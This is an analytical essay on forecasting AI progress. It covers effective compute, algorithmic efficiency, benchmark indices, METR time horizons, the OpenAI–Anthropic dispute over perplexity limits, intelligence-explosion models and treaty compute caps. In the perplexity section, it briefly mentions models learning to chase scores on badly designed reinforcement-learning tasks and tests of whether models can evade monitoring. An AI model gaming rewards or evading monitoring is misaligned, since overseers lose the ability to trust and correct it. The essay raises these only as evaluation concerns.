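Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and learning to reason makes it as good as a model with ten times the training compute. By Hoffmann's rule, the larger model would have about 320 billion parameters. Suppose the larger model answers a question in 500 tokens and the reasoning model takes 15,000.

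| | Reasoning model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Compute per answer (FLOP) | 3 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Training plus 1 million answers (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Training plus 100 billion answers (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The reasoning model saves about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses about 2.7 × 10^15 more for each answer. The extra compute cancels the saving after roughly 4 billion answers, or about six weeks for a company handling 100 million questions a day. This estimate ignores the compute used for reinforcement learning, which would make the saving run out sooner. Someone who used the model for just one very hard problem would keep almost all of the saving.

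A single gain of ten is therefore accurate for a forecast of which systems developers will be able to train. It would be badly wrong for a forecast of how many copies they will be able to run, and Cotra's definition of a transformative model depends on people running many copies. The gain depends on both training compute and compute per answer, so to reduce it to one number, a forecaster has to fix compute per answer or say how it changes.

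The older model should also get the same compute for each answer. For example, it could make thirty attempts and choose the most common result. If that closed half the gap between the models, the gain from learning to reason would be smaller than a comparison with single attempts suggests.

One reader of MIRI's estimate of a 60-fold yearly gain asked why the use of more inference compute should count as a flaw in the comparison, when nobody would object that later models are more likely to be Transformers. Switching to a better design is what algorithmic progress is. The reply was that the estimate was meant to capture what people spend to get a given benefit. That distinction is fair, because the Transformer reduced the compute people needed, while reasoning moves some of it to inference, which an estimate of training compute leaves out.

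Moving compute in this way costs money. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent improvement on benchmarks required more expensive models. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, used METR's data on time horizons to compare the cost of running models with the cost of paying people to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Across successive leading models, the cost of running a model at its time horizon had not risen relative to the human cost. Even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

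These findings are compatible. Newer models take on longer tasks, which cost more to run, but a person would also charge more to do them. Redwood's result is decent evidence that progress doesn't come only from using more inference. But it compares prices with wages, so it doesn't give a value in training compute.

A technique that moves compute from training to inference makes progress look faster in estimates based on training compute and slower in those based on the price of running a model.

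### A paradigm with a steeper curve

Under a future paradigm, doubling compute might improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Some forecasters have disagreed about how to describe this case. Any improvement in capability is by definition an increase in effective compute, so progress by this measure would be enormous. But researchers working within the new paradigm might see their algorithms become only slightly more efficient.

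Both descriptions are correct, because they use different reference algorithms. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, the old method's equivalent compute grows roughly as the tenth power of compute in the new paradigm. If the two methods perform equally well at C₀, then:

equivalent compute in the old paradigm ≈ C₀ × (C/C₀)^10

Suppose the old and new methods perform equally well at 10^27 FLOP, about the size of today's largest training runs. A developer who then uses ten times as much compute with the new method gets a result that would take about 10^37 FLOP with the old one. If researchers double the new method's efficiency, the gain is a factor of 2 when measured in the new method's compute, but about 1,000 when measured in the old method's.

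The conversion would still work arithmetically for Cotra's central estimate of 10^35 FLOP. The developer would reach it with about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, a little over a year after the crossing if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. But a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend in N would have expected the remaining factor of a hundred million to take much longer. The new paradigm's exponent would determine the date, and nobody could measure that exponent before the paradigm was invented.

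### A brain-like paradigm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks human-level AI will probably come from a different learning algorithm than the one large language models use, similar to the one in the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He doesn't expect large language models to reach that level, however much developers scale them up or train them further.

His main argument is that the brain proves such an algorithm exists. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, and that this algorithm must be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. Humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same kind of brain. Nobody knows how the algorithm works despite decades of research, so Byrnes concludes that at least one important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

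He also expects it to need very little compute. He guesses that one consumer graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. Such a chip performs roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, so a year of training would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Cotra's central estimate is about 30 trillion times larger. If steady progress halved the compute needed every 2.5 years, a gain of that size would take about 110 years. If language models can't reach the same level at all, no finite multiple of compute can express the gain over them.

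The brain is strong evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, but much weaker evidence that one could run on a single graphics chip. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses. A model that needed a one-byte parameter for each would fill about 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a chip. The recurrent designs that now compete with Transformers perform only about as well, which may mean that scale matters more than the details of the algorithm. Byrnes would answer that these are all variations on the same kind of learning, so they are little evidence about a different kind.

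His view also conflicts with Shulman's reason for expecting a smooth trend. If human-level AI needs only about 10^21 FLOP, researchers have had enough compute for years without finding the paradigm. Its arrival would then depend on when somebody has the right idea, so growth in physical or effective compute would be a poor guide to the date.

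## What performance is measured, and whether quantity can replace quality

An old algorithm with more compute may match a new one on one measure of performance but fall far short on another.

In her 2021 exchange with Xu, Kosoy argued that even if forecasters could extend the 2020 compute-performance curve as far as they liked, they would still need to know what level of performance on it corresponds to transformative AI. She asked whether modern algorithms had a "real life elo" that could be compared with a human's, and added that Cotra's horizon anchors didn't use anything like that. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

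Chess has such a scale because people and programs can play each other. Rebel 6, for example, is rated 941 points below Stockfish 13, which gives it an expected score of about 0.4 per cent against Stockfish. But most useful work isn't a contest between two players, so nobody can rate a scientist and a language model this way.

### Matching scores and extending them

To measure a compute-equivalent gain, researchers only need to know when two models perform equally well. They don't need to know whether the step from 60 to 70 is as big as the step from 70 to 80, so squaring every score would leave the gain unchanged. The spacing between scores matters once the new method reaches a score that no old model has reached, because researchers then have to extend the old method's curve of score against compute, and the curve's shape depends on the spacing.

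A single benchmark can be used to convert algorithmic progress into equivalent compute only in the middle of its range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25 per cent, GPT-2 scored 32.4, GPT-3 scored 43.9 and GPT-4 scored 86.4, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025, and scores much above 93 are impossible without cheating because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. The test could be used to compare the methods behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, but near the ceiling, a half-point difference could change the estimate of a new method's worth from twice the compute to a hundred times.

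The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The index fits this formula to all the scores at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here, s is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula is similar to the one used for Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that it scored 150.

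Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter. A September 2026 Epoch AI analysis estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Two models with the same ECI do about equally well on benchmarks overall, so the index is good enough for matching models by performance. It is less reliable for extrapolating a trend, because the spacing between scores depends on the formula. The formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50 to 73, but other formulas might fit the benchmark results equally well. A straight line relating the index to the logarithm of compute could therefore become a curve under another reasonable formula. The index also doesn't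 rate people, so it doesn't show what score a transformative model would have.

The choice of benchmarks affects the trend too. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that came around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Many new benchmarks from that period test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, so part of the acceleration may come from testing models on what they had just become good at. METR's time horizons began growing faster in the same year, but they rely heavily on programming tasks, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

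### Measuring models in human hours

Time horizons are closest to what Kosoy asked for, because they are measured by the time people take to do a task. They have a real zero, and two hours is twice as long as one. But by the same calculation, METR's human testers had a horizon of only about an hour and a half and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, which doesn't make Opus eight times as good an engineer as the testers.

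Time horizons are also hard to interpret as amounts of ability. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, one new version added more than all previous AI research had. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which seems more sensible, but the data don't establish which scale is right. The estimates are also noisy for the best models because few tasks are long enough to test them. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

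METR updated its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on capabilities that matter for AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, for example, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

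A gain measured on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be much larger than the gain on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument from OpenAI's internal data. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than would be expected from extrapolating METR's trend. So if an old method with more compute matched a new one's time horizon, the two would be equivalent for the tested tasks, but not necessarily for running a research project.

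### The dispute over perplexity

The choice of measure became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to limit AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pre-training. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity is e^loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so it ranks models in the same order as loss.

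OpenAI measured loss on company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

Loss has an advantage over training compute for this purpose. A better method reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP, so a limit on loss would still apply when a limit on FLOP would not. A limit on loss therefore acts as a limit on the effective compute used in pre-training, and nobody has to estimate a conversion rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for many such schemes.

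Converting OpenAI's losses back into compute is much harder. Mint's *Explained* lists the problems that Pachocki acknowledged, including that nobody knows the loss floor. If the scaling exponent is 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues measured on web text, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 40 times as much compute with a floor of 0.2, and about 14,000 times as much with a floor of 0.6. OpenAI could narrow this range with its own compute-performance curves, but outsiders have only the losses.

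Comparisons also depend on how each developer splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer uses 10 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token rises by 11 per cent even if the model is just as good, because each token contains more to predict. A loss of 0.91 would become 1.01, worse than GPT-3.5's. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

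Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on his reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

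| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the institute, these scores can be compared with one another but not directly with the public scores.

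Going from GPT-4o to o3 raised the index score by 22 points but barely changed the loss, so the improvements to reasoning had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 when measured by loss. The additional pre-training behind GPT-4.5 raised the index score by only 10 points. The two measures rank o3 and GPT-4.5 in opposite orders, so they can't give the same figure for how much compute the difference between the models is worth.

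Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in loss. Among models with the same pre-training perplexity, the ECI rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models, but it suggests that a forecaster who counts only improvements in loss could miss about half of recent progress.

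IT之家 also reports that Kaplan worries that developers could game a limit on loss, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach models to chase scores. He would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is finished, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside audits. OpenAI's position is fairly similar. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't capture gains from reasoning, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

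Neither company can predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Developers didn't learn that a loss of 0.76 was low enough for open problems in mathematics until a model reached it. A forecaster might predict next year's loss accurately and still not know whether it is low enough for transformative AI.

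### Cheaper work and new work

Effective compute also combines two kinds of progress. A better algorithm can let a company do the same tasks with less compute, or produce a model that can do tasks no earlier model could.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses one stock of effective compute, which developers divide between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones. Together, these uses determine which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this approach reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and doesn't capture how an improvement's effect may vary with the scale of computation. *GATE* also leaves out the availability and quality of data.

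In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Economists' standard model of research adds up researchers in units of efficiency, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, as well as the idea that many copies of a weaker AI model could replace a strong one.

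Cotra's conversion concerns training compute, so this isn't a direct objection to it. More training compute can turn quantity into quality because it produces a better model. More inference compute only provides more copies of the same model, or more time for each copy to think. Tadepalli also uses the term "effective compute", but he means inference compute multiplied by how efficiently models use it, which is easier to think of as AI labour.

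In his model, AI research consists of many different tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The number of human researchers, L, and the amount of physical compute are fixed. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and supplies as much labour as X researchers, total research capacity R can't exceed either of these limits:

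R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The constant σ describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. A value of zero would mean that more work on one task can't make up for less work on another at all.

Neither increasing AI labour nor widening the range of tasks that models can do can replace the other for long. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its models can do half the tasks, the second limit implies that even unlimited AI labour couldn't raise its capacity above that of about 5,900 researchers, because people would still have to do the other half. If its models can do 99 per cent of the tasks but supply only as much labour as 1,000 people, the first limit implies that its capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because the laboratory is spreading the same compute over more tasks.

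### Whether AI progress could sustain itself

Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional compute or human researchers. This would be difficult because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He calculates a return for each kind of progress, which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue.

The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which multiplies it by 2.5 each year, and that research effort grows at 0.86, which multiplies it by nearly 2.4. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed for progress to sustain itself.

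For capability, he uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better algorithms. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, which means doubling research effort raises the limit set by human work about 11-fold.

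Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the simulations, both returns exceeded 1, so progress kept accelerating. In another 37 per cent, only the return for capability did.

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is a share of simulations, not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the inputs to reflect studies of past AI development, and he thinks such noisy data can't support a precise probability. The growth rates also come from different periods. His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be a major bottleneck. It also excludes complete automation of research by AI and an explosion driven by AI with better research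 judgement than any person.

The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. For this rate, Tadepalli combined one estimate based on the price of using models with three from studies of training, although he says that training efficiency isn't the right quantity for his model. The 49 per cent figure is therefore subject to much of the uncertainty in earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

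His model also lets quantity replace quality within a task, so an AI that does a task outstandingly counts the same as one that does it adequately at low cost. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. It is reasonable for tasks such as fixing simple software bugs, but much less convincing for choosing a research direction or designing an evaluation. If none of a model's evaluations is useful, running a thousand copies of it won't necessarily produce a useful one, and somebody would still have to recognise a useful one if it appeared.

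### The case for one number

A single number is still a reasonable simplification if the different kinds of progress tend to move together. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why an index like the ECI can summarise performance across benchmarks. Efficiency gains can also lead to new capabilities, because a developer that finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute can use the saved compute for a larger run and get a model that does new tasks.

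Tadepalli makes a similar simplification. In his model, efficiency and capability both depend on a single level of technology, and each responds to it at a fixed rate. One number therefore determines both, though they can affect research differently. A forecaster could likewise treat effective compute as a rough index of technology and use it to estimate several kinds of performance, provided that the relations between them stay stable.

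The shift to reasoning models shows that the relationship between pre-training loss and capability is not always stable. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose a great deal while pre-training loss barely changed. A forecaster could handle this by using loss for pre-training and adding a separate gain for later training, measured on the tasks that matter to the forecast, but would need evidence for each added number. Tadepalli's model has six inputs, and his range for efficiency growth alone runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. *GATE* is less realistic in this respect, but Epoch AI chose its simpler framework partly to keep the model tractable. That compromise is sensible for a rough forecast of when developers could train a certain kind of model, but it leaves out too much to estimate how much research a million copies could do.

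## What happens to forecasts when the conversion factor changes

Cotra made her forecast in 2020, so forecasters can now compare her assumptions with several years of data. Scott Alexander does this in his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, using a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. The expected figure for physical compute below is calculated from the other two expected figures.

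| Yearly growth | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on chip prices and company spending, but she left out the growing length of training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute.

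Alexander attributes the error in Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress to her main source, Hernandez and Brown, because the AlexNet accuracy they used as a target was easy to reach by 2019. That choice of target explains about two thirds of the error. The rest comes from Cotra's own adjustment, since she deliberately chose a slower rate than the 1.7-fold gain a year that Hernandez and Brown had measured.

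Effective compute would close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between the largest training runs of 2020 and her central estimate in about 22 years at the expected rate and in 12 at the observed one. Correcting only the rate for algorithms gives 13 years, while correcting only physical compute gives 18. (Cotra's median date was later than 22 years away because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

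### Davidson's model and the tournament

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy and built on Cotra's forecast, made the same mistake about algorithms. As an illustration, Davidson suggested that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, it would be worth about 240.

The model also accounts for AI helping to develop better AI. It splits research and other work into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. AI then speeds up research on software and chips, which raises effective compute further. Davidson assumed that developers would build more capable AI by improving and scaling up current methods, so the model doesn't represent a new paradigm separately. Alexander reports that adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

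With Epoch AI's numbers, Crox's version of the model gives a date of about 2030. The faster growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a higher estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already do, which lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. Alexander takes the 2030 date as evidence that Cotra's method was sound and one input was wrong. But the higher estimate of AI capability is largely a judgement, so the date's agreement with today's shorter forecasts is weaker support for the method than it seems.

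A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how a better estimate of algorithmic progress can still produce a worse predicted date. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the answers of about 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) into Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
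| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on that run to double after 2025 | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their much lower spending forecasts outweighed this difference. Epoch AI estimated that a training run had already cost more than $35 million by 2023. The comparison on algorithms is loose because the tournament asked only about matching AlexNet, while Cotra was forecasting progress towards a transformative model.

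The 2090 date doesn't reflect the superforecasters' own view. With their inputs, the model gave a 35 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. Most of that difference must come from parts of the model that the tournament didn't ask about, such as the 10^35 FLOP.

### Halving the need every eight months

With a halving time of 2.5 years, Cotra's 10^35 FLOP falls to about 4 × 10^32 by 2040. With Ho and colleagues' eight months, there are thirty halvings in those twenty years:

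10^35 / 2^30 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

That is about a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Both forecasts start from 10^35, but their different halving times lead to estimates of the compute needed in 2040 that differ by a factor of more than four million.

The effect on the date depends on how physical compute grows. The table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes that the largest training run grows fivefold a year, either indefinitely or until 2030.

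| Halving time | Need in 2040 (FLOP) | Date if compute keeps growing | Date if compute stops growing in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4 × 10^32 | about 2035 | about 2062 |
| 8 months | 10^26 | about 2030 | about 2031 |

While compute grows this fast, even a huge error in the conversion factor moves the forecast date by only about five years. If compute stops growing, the same error moves the date by three decades, because better algorithms have to close all the remaining gap.

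Cotra let users change her inputs, but her model still gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised Cotra for entering the halving times as single numbers. If she had used ranges, the model would probably have shown how much its forecast depended on them.

### The same growth from different causes

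A forecast that uses a range of halving times still assumes that progress depends on time. Gundlach and colleagues question this assumption because the compute used to train notable AI models grew about as steadily as their algorithmic efficiency appeared to. Part of the yearly gain may therefore come from using the same methods in larger training runs.

Suppose that a method's advantage over the reference algorithm grows as C^b, where C is training compute, and that new ideas add a further factor of I each year at every scale. If compute grows by a factor of G each year, then:

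yearly growth in effective compute = G × G^b × I

The observed figures are 3.6 for G and 3.0 for G^b × I, the total attributed to algorithms. If b = 0, all of the 3.0 comes from new ideas. If b = 0.39, the value implied by the fitted exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, larger runs contribute a factor of 1.65 and new ideas only 1.82. Both values of b fit the yearly growth data equally well, and their forecasts differ only if G changes.

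| Yearly growth in physical compute | Effective compute, b = 0 | Effective compute, b = 0.1 | Effective compute, b = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | about 11-fold | about 11-fold | about 11-fold |
| 2-fold | 6.0-fold | 5.7-fold | 4.8-fold |
| None | 3.0-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold |

A forecaster who assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate can therefore get the right total with the wrong explanation. But if compute did not grow for ten years, effective compute would rise 59,000-fold with b = 0, about 16,000-fold with b = 0.1 and only 400-fold with b = 0.39.

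The value of b since 2020 is unknown. The figure of 0.39 is probably too high for a forecast in 2020-equivalent FLOP, because the Transformer was already a 2020 method. Tian and colleagues' formula implies a value of roughly 0.1 for mixture-of-experts. Nobody has comparable measurements for training with reinforcement learning, but Forethought suspects that its benefits grow strongly with scale, because a small model rarely succeeds and so has few successes to learn from.

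The December 2025 update of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* still uses effective compute, but it replaces Cotra's biological anchors with METR's time horizons. Its forecasters estimate how fast the horizon lengthens as effective compute grows, guess what horizon would be enough to automate all coding at an AI company, and calculate the effective compute needed to reach it. They argue that benchmark results are now better evidence about this requirement than comparisons with the brain. They also argue that modelling lets others inspect their reasoning, and that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

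This approach can also protect the forecast from errors in estimating past algorithmic progress. If the forecasters overestimate how fast algorithms improved, they will also underestimate how much each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthened the horizon. The two errors cancel as long as compute and algorithms keep growing in the same proportions. They stop cancelling when growth in compute slows, as the forecasters expect.

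The forecasters have limited confidence in the model's result. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, is "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend.

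### When compute grows more slowly

A slowdown in compute growth is plausible because larger data centres take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. If OpenAI's growth continued on trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for a while if companies devoted more of their compute to them.

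Slower growth in compute could also delay the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for research:

growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ is how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If growth in training and experimental compute slows together, algorithmic progress slows in proportion. For example, if the growth rate of compute halves, from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, algorithmic progress falls from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 3.3-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but each doubling of efficiency would take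 longer than the last.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. The model predicts that AI will reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029, the date implied by the past trend. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

One forecasting model keeps the constant multiplier and still makes algorithmic progress depend on compute. The test of the multiplier used language models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope relating time horizon to training compute fitted both families fairly well. This supports parallel curves, but both families are Transformers from 2024, so it is weak evidence on whether the curves of 2020 and 2030 would be parallel.

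The forecast also assumes that a shortage of compute, never of researchers, limits progress. It therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up research by supplying much more labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the model would stop applying if AI systems did so.

### Better software on the same chips

Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments to consider how algorithms would progress if compute stayed fixed. The estimated total gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually followed, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, efficiency therefore doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

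The newer version's totals for 2012 to 2023 imply a doubling about every 11 months along the historical path and every 21 months for small models, so progress along the historical path is still about twice as fast. The gap would be wider in a like-for-like comparison, because only the small-model total includes gains from better data and tokenization. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they give for hardware under Moore's law.

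Even the slower rates are hard to project forwards. Most of the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which developers can't do again.

These results could lower or raise expectations of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. The argument for lowering them is that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, so future progress probably will be too. But the results also make past progress a worse guide to future progress, which could raise expectations. Forethought suggests that new algorithms become worth using at each scale of compute. Researchers at 10^32 FLOP might find many good methods that nobody could have recognised at 10^27, and AI systems could then work through these methods quickly without any further growth in compute.

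*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI, also gives reasons for and against expecting such an explosion. Earlier studies assumed that software improves 3-fold a year. Ho's own estimate of 10-fold would make research look several times more productive, and an explosion more likely. But those studies credit research effort with gains that may have come from larger training runs. On balance, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out. He also points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

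Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over AI research. They convert this to 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The conversion works if a tenfold gain from software alone produces as much progress as a tenfold gain from the recent mixture of software and chips. If many of the best methods help only in larger training runs, developers with a fixed stock of chips may not be able to achieve all of those gains.

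### How long a limit on training compute lasts

Governments that want to restrict powerful AI can limit training compute, which is easier to measure than ability. Better algorithms weaken such a limit by letting developers train more capable models without exceeding it. One proposed treaty, which Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and partly for that reason they would also restrict research on algorithms.

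The table shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to match one that uses 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Years until the cap allows today's largest runs to be matched |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | The treaty's assumption | 6.3 |
| 1.9-fold | Doubling every 13 months | 11 |
| 1.5-fold | Doubling every 21 months | 17 |

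If progress at fixed compute is slow, the cap lasts much longer and there is less need to restrict research. But the two slowest rates come from models trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP, so they are only a rough guide to progress at the cap. Catch-up progress also matters more for the cap than for a forecast of the frontier, because the cap fails as soon as somebody can reproduce what already exists. Distillation from an existing large model would count too, unless the rules included the larger model's compute.

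None of these rates allows for a new paradigm like the one Byrnes expects. If somebody published one, the cap could become useless immediately.

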